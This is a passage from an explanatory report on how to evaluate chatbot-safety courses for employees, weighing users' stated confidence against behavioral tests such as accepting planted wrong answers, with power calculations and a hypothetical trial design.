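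Giving each person more than one chance to make an error also helps, but less than one might expect. If people saw 20 wrong answers each and their mistakes were unrelated, the second trial would need only about 160 people per group. In reality, some people accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything, so a person's twentieth answer adds less information than the first answer of someone new. The number needed is

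people per group = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ÷ m

where n is the number needed with one answer each, m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. If ρ is .2, the trial needs 3,200 × 4.8 ÷ 20, or about 770 people per group.

Few studies are this large. Those in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants. A study of that size, with two equal groups and one answer per person, could reliably detect a drop in the error rate from 10% only if the rate fell to about 2.5% or lower.

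A trial that is too small to detect a change in behavior can lead researchers to conclude that training affects only people's confidence. Suppose a course raises confidence by half a standard deviation and reduces errors from 10% to 8%. A trial with 64 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the first effect but only about a 7% chance of detecting the second. It will usually find a significant rise in confidence and no significant change in errors, even though the course improved both.

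Behavioral measures are much cheaper when a computer system already records the behavior. UC San Diego Health could include nearly 20,000 employees in its phishing trial because sending one more fake email costs almost nothing.

### Ready-made questionnaires and missing answer keys

Researchers choose self-reports partly because of cost and partly because self-reports suit studies of attitudes. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used a survey and written answers to study trust. It deliberately left out how often programmers accepted the AI's code, because acceptance measures reliance rather than trust. This is reasonable for a study of trust, but such a study wouldn't show whether programmers accept code with security holes.

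Questionnaires are also easy to reuse. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that researchers have often validated rating scales on large populations. The same trust questions work for a chatbot that gives medical advice and one that writes code, whereas a test with planted errors needs new errors for each subject area.

Still, Lai and colleagues found that many researchers wrote their own survey questions instead of reusing standard scales, often without publishing the questions. They also found that researchers seldom justified their choice between self-reports and behavior, and suggest that some may have chosen whichever data were easier to collect.

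Habits within research groups may also affect which measures studies use. In Raees and Papangelis's table, all five studies that used the Trust in Automation questionnaire were co-authored by Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju. The same five studies reported relative AI reliance, as did three others co-authored by Niklas Kühl. So eight of the ten studies that reported relative AI reliance come from two networks of collaborators, and its popularity in the review doesn't mean that the whole field has adopted it.

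A harder problem is that many chatbot conversations have no correct answer to score against. All 22 studies in the review had people choose among fixed options, such as whether to approve a loan. Bogani and colleagues could score their participants because existing datasets recorded which emails were fraudulent and which species each bird belonged to. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer and that research on how to measure reliance on it is scarce. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. For example, nobody can mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong when someone asks whether to leave a partner.

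Acceptance is also harder to record in chat, where people can keep only part of an answer, than in programming tools, where they accept or reject a suggested line of code with a keystroke. But many long answers contain checkable facts, such as a drug dose or a legal deadline, and a study can measure whether people catch errors in those facts even if the advice as a whole has no right answer.

### What chat logs can show

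Chat logs let researchers study behavior in large numbers of real conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to contribute theirs.

A language model labeled users' replies as "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation (for example, "What is your source?"), "challenging" if they disputed the answer or proposed a correction, and "accepting" if the user simply went on. Of the 368,644 replies to answers that users could have checked, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

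This measure differs from the share of answers that people verify. A user who looks up a claim in a search engine, finds that it is true and continues the conversation counts as accepting it. The logs also don't record clicks on sources. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the reply comes from the same chatbot that may have made the mistake. One person reviewed 200 examples that the model had labeled as checking and 200 that it had labeled as challenging, and found that 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels were right. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

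More checking and challenging in the logs also doesn't necessarily mean users are more careful, because people have more to dispute when a chatbot makes more mistakes. Conversations with an unusually high rate of checking and challenging were most common in technical help (14.0%) and much rarer in writing (5.2%). People who ask for technical help may be more careful, but they also find out quickly when code doesn't run. The logs don't show which challenges were justified, so someone who disputed every right answer would look as careful as someone who caught every error.

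Users who question one answer often question the next. Biswas and Lin found that this is mostly because users are more skeptical in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. This fits the finding that people range from always checking to never checking. A few very skeptical users can therefore raise the average rate of questioning in a company's logs while most of their colleagues accept whatever they read.

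Logs could still help evaluate a safety course. A company could train a random half of its staff and compare the two groups' chatbot conversations over the next few months. Experts who didn't know which employees had taken the course would mark a random sample of the chatbot's answers as right or wrong. The company could then see whether trained employees dispute more of the wrong answers without disputing more of the right ones. To learn whether they also check facts elsewhere, the company would need their browsing records, or their finished documents to see whether the chatbot's mistakes ended up in them.

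## When is stated confidence worth measuring, and how should it be paired with behavior?

Chat logs can show that an employee used an AI tool, but not whether she felt free to refuse it. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses that they may decline an AI system that writes up their conversations with patients. If every nurse uses it, they may all like it, or some may be afraid to say no. The hospital can find out only by asking them, preferably in an anonymous survey. People's own reports are also the best evidence of whether a warning harms them by making them anxious about every message they send.

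In these cases the self-report measures the outcome itself. It can still mislead, since people may give the answer they think their employer wants. A nurse who feels able to refuse may also be wrong about how the hospital treats nurses who do, so the hospital should also check what happens to them.

### Confidence as a cause of checking

Confidence may also determine what people do next, because someone who is sure of an answer has no obvious reason to check it. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* reports an experiment on judging colors in which people chose to look again more often when they were less confident, even after adjustment for their accuracy and speed. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* summarizes findings that people set more reminders when they trust their memory less, even if it is no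 worse than other people's, and that this also holds in daily life. *Thinking without knowing* describes a study in which consumers who felt they knew more were less likely to use an educational website about buying a home.

Confidence also predicts whether people ask for AI advice. In the first event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants could choose whether to see the AI's suggestions. For each additional standard deviation of confidence in their own planning, the odds that they asked fell to about a fifth. For each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI, the odds were about five times as high. How often people said they used AI in daily life did not predict whether they asked (r = .06). A question about the task at hand therefore predicted requests for advice much better than one about general habits.

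More self-confidence can help or harm a chatbot user. She may ask the chatbot less often, so she avoids some wrong answers but also misses some right ones. But if she is already sure that the answer on her screen is right, she may not check it. An evaluator needs to know what people are confident about to predict which of these will happen.

Most of this evidence is correlational. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that little research directly examines what happens when people's confidence is distorted. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) comes closer, with two experiments in which 86 students diagnosed invented patients from symptoms that appeared in stages. The researchers randomly assigned the students to get no help, to study a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand,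 or to keep the sheet throughout. In the second experiment, students could ask for more symptoms or stop.

| | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in the first diagnosis | 16 points | 28 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more symptoms, first decision | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for more symptoms, second decision | 45% | 33% | 61% |

Students who had studied the sheet briefly were the most overconfident and asked for the least information. A short safety course may likewise make people check less, because it gives them only a little knowledge.

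The experiment doesn't prove that confidence made the students stop early. They may have thought they had already learned what they needed from the sheet. Overconfidence can also reflect lower accuracy. In the first experiment, students who had studied the sheet briefly were 16 points more overconfident than students without it, but 9 of those points came from less accurate diagnoses and only about 7 from higher confidence. In the second experiment, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, so asking for less information did no clear harm. Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses after collecting the data, and their figures on requests cover only 74 of the 86 students.

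### Confidence that can be right or wrong

Confidence in a particular answer is easier to check than a general self-rating, and researchers can pay people to state it honestly. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show immature cells, which can be a sign of cancer. A better Brier score in the final test gave them a higher chance of winning a $4 bonus.

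Under this rule, people do best by saying what they believe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a cell is immature. If she says 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.30, and if she hedges and says 50%, it is 0.25. Both raise her expected score and so reduce her chance of a bonus.

People can't reliably report whether they are well calibrated. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) had 241 people predict strangers' incomes from short profiles. Some received help with calibration, such as having to think of reasons their prediction might be wrong. Participants who received no help had the worst-calibrated confidence, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two groups whose calibration improved rated theirs.

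There is some evidence that well-calibrated people benefit more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed X-ray diagnoses by 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained about half a percentage point more from the AI, a difference as large as the average gain.

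But this result depends on how one measures calibration. When Martin used a measure that compares confidence and accuracy separately at each level of confidence, the association was no longer significant (p = .24). The result also doesn't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help them.

### Can training fix confidence, and does that fix conduct?

Calibration is hard to teach. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) gave people feedback based on a scoring rule in two experiments with 1,481 participants in total, but the feedback did not improve calibration. They note that effective methods usually require intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* cites meta-analytic evidence that calibration training does help students judge their own work,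 but predicts less straightforward results when students write with AI.

The experiment with blood cells improved calibration in an unusual way, by having people practice with an underconfident AI. Its 300 novices practiced on images alongside an AI that was 94% accurate, then judged new images without it. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Others saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and others saw only its verdicts. Calibration error fell by about a third among people who had seen the cautious probabilities and did not fall in the other groups.

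Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear advantage for the cautious display. People who saw it probably learned mostly to avoid extreme numbers, and less about which images were difficult. That helps overconfident people like these novices, but it could make a cautious person underconfident.

Even successful calibration training may not make people safer. In a later experiment by Ma and colleagues, 117 people predicted incomes with advice from an AI that was correct 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half of them first practiced with feedback on how well their own confidence matched their accuracy. They then rejected less of the AI's correct advice than the control group did, but they did not accept significantly less of its incorrect advice.

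The reason may be that trained participants more often sided with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This is sensible when the AI's confidence is a good guide, but they made more errors than the control group when it was misleading. This is a serious drawback because chatbots often state falsehoods confidently. People may be able to learn to discount misleading confidence. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) got better at interpreting an AI's confidence over repeated trials, even when the researchers had inverted it. But chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right.

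The benefits in Ma and colleagues' experiment may also have come from practice. The trained group had an extra session with feedback, and it was already more accurate than the control group before seeing any of the AI's advice.

Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, tested whether correcting people's confidence changes what they do. People in earlier studies had underestimated their memory and set too many reminders. Training corrected the underconfidence, but people still set too many reminders, perhaps because reminders save effort. The title of another paper, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, suggests that training can improve behavior.

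Giving people feedback on their behavior may work better. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), people practiced fractions with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The message roughly halved the odds of requesting a full solution and raised the odds of success by about 50% on a later test without AI. Awarding more points for exercises solved with less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

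The experiment included 704 people, and the researchers registered their outcome measures in advance. But it doesn't show which part of the message mattered, and it concerns learning, not catching errors. People who do more of the work themselves might also notice more of an AI's mistakes, but that would need a separate test.

### Why behavior can mislead too

Researchers often use an AI that is wrong in a quarter or half of cases so that they can keep their trials small. People may behave differently when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A course could therefore work well in a test with many errors but fail with a chatbot that is wrong once in fifty answers.

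Asking people to judge an answer also prompts them to be suspicious of it. If this makes even untrained participants careful, the experiment may miss a benefit that the course would have in ordinary work, where nobody reminds them. Trained participants may also try harder because they know what the researchers hope to see. A test two days after a course can't show whether people still check answers months later.

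Hiding the test solves some of these problems but raises ethical ones. People can't fully consent to a test they don't know about, and they may act on a planted error before anyone corrects it. Employees may also feel tricked by their employer. Researchers can explain the test afterwards, but those employees may then warn colleagues who haven't taken it yet.

Single tasks are too unreliable to rank individuals, as the earlier calculation showed. Peh and colleagues point out that AI adds more randomness, because it can answer the same question correctly for one person and incorrectly for another. This is a bigger problem for an employer certifying each employee than for a researcher comparing two large groups.

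### A trial of a chatbot-safety course

A hypothetical trial shows how to combine confidence and behavior. A company wants to know whether a one-hour safety course helps its staff use a chatbot that answers questions about contracts. It randomly assigns 400 employees to the course and 400 to an active control, a class of the same length on how to make the chatbot write in the company's style. Both groups get the same time with a teacher and the chatbot, so a difference between them is probably due to the safety lessons.

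Experts check a sample of the chatbot's answers and find that 10% are wrong. Six weeks after the classes, the company starts mixing 40 recorded answers, including four wrong ones, into each employee's ordinary work. Using recorded answers ensures that everyone faces the same errors. If the chatbot were wrong less often, the company would need to add more right answers to keep the test realistic.

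All participants agreed at the start that the company might test them during the year, but they don't know when. Managers never see individual results, and a reviewer corrects every planted error before anyone acts on it. The company records which answers employees use in their finished work and whether they open the contract to check.

The company decides in advance that accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one:

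harm score = 5 × wrong answers accepted + right answers rejected

Employees in the control group are expected to accept two of the four wrong answers and reject 3.6 of the 36 right ones, for an average score of 13.6. A course that only made employees more suspicious would worsen the score. If it halved the number of wrong answers they accepted without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, they would reject about 9.8 right answers, and the average score would rise to 14.8.

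The company also sets the smallest effect of interest, the smallest improvement that would make the course worth an hour of everyone's time. It chooses a fall of two points, or two fewer wrong answers accepted for every five employees. Even if a fifth of the employees drop out, the trial has about an 88% chance of detecting such a fall, assuming that one person's answers correlate at .2.

| Fall in harm score (95% interval) | Conclusion |
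|---|---|
| 2.6 points (1.3 to 3.9) | The course helps, probably by enough |
| 0.4 points (−0.9 to 1.7) | Any benefit is too small to justify the course |
| 1.2 points (−0.1 to 2.5) | The trial can't tell |

Employees rate their general skill at detecting chatbot errors before the class, right after it, and after the hidden test. After the test, they also attend an announced session where they judge 20 more answers and state how sure they are of each verdict, with a bonus that depends on their Brier score. This session has to come last because asking about confidence would reveal the hidden test and might change how people work, as it may have in the experiments with film questions.

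### Four possible results

The company first compares changes in general self-ratings between the two groups, as an ordinary course evaluation might, and then compares harm scores.

| | Harm score falls enough | Harm score doesn't fall enough |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises more than in the control group | Keep the course, and check whether confidence rose too far | Don't present the course as a safety measure, and look for a decline in checking |
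| Confidence doesn't rise more | Keep the course | Drop or redesign the course |

Even if both improve, relying only on the survey in future would be premature, because the employees who gained the most confidence may not be the ones who improved. The announced session may also show that confidence has risen too far. If trained employees are on average 96% sure of their verdicts but right 90% of the time, they are overconfident even though they make fewer mistakes than before.

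If employees become more confident but don't behave better, the company can't claim that the course makes anyone safer, though this doesn't prove that the course did harm. Overconfident employees might gradually stop checking, just as the students with the symptom sheet asked for less information, so the company should track how often employees open the contracts and should repeat the hidden test a few months later.

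If behavior improves while confidence stays flat or falls, the company should keep offering the course, even though a feedback form would make it look useless. The course may have shown overconfident employees how much they had been overlooking. The company should still investigate a large drop in confidence, because some employees may have become anxious or stopped using the chatbot. The harm score would not detect that they had stopped asking questions, because it covers only the answers they receive.

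When neither improves, the company can drop the course only if the interval rules out a fall of two points. A short knowledge test would help the company decide what to change. Employees who can't explain how to check an answer may need better teaching, while those who can explain it but don't check may need more time or easier access to the contracts.

### When confidence can stand in for conduct

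In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome researchers care about, as blood pressure can stand in for strokes. Medical researchers have learned to be careful with such measures, partly because of a trial of two drugs for people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death in these patients. But in results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

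The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed criteria for a valid surrogate in 1989. Applied to a safety course, with confidence as the surrogate and conduct as the outcome, they require that:

- the course changes confidence
- the course changes conduct
- confidence predicts conduct
- among people with the same confidence, those who took the course behave no differently from those who didn't

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that among employees who rate their skill at 4 out of 5, those who took the safety course accept 40% of wrong answers and the rest accept 50%. The self-rating then misses part of the course's effect. This comparison can mislead, though, because the course may have changed which employees give themselves a 4, so the two groups may no longer be comparable.

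Researchers can also compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. For chatbot courses, this would take many trials that measured both confidence and behavior, and very few exist. The results so far are not encouraging. The visual lesson on AI-made images improved detection without significantly changing confidence. The Estonian text made students feel better informed but apparently led them to reject more correct answers.

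Behavior can also be a poor proxy for harm. A person can open a source and still miss the error, and the students who asked for fewer symptoms were not clearly worse at diagnosis. The hidden test is a closer measure of harm because it records the mistakes themselves, but the company would still want to know whether errors in its contract work become rarer.

Stated confidence can substitute for a behavioral test in limited cases. Once several trials of a course have shown that confidence and behavior change together, a company could use self-ratings to monitor later rounds of the same course with similar staff. It would still have to repeat the behavioral test occasionally, especially after switching chatbots, because a new model may make different mistakes.

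Confidence in individual answers is more worth measuring than a general self-rating. But researchers can score it only if they already know which answers are right, and in that case it takes little extra effort to also measure which answers people accept.
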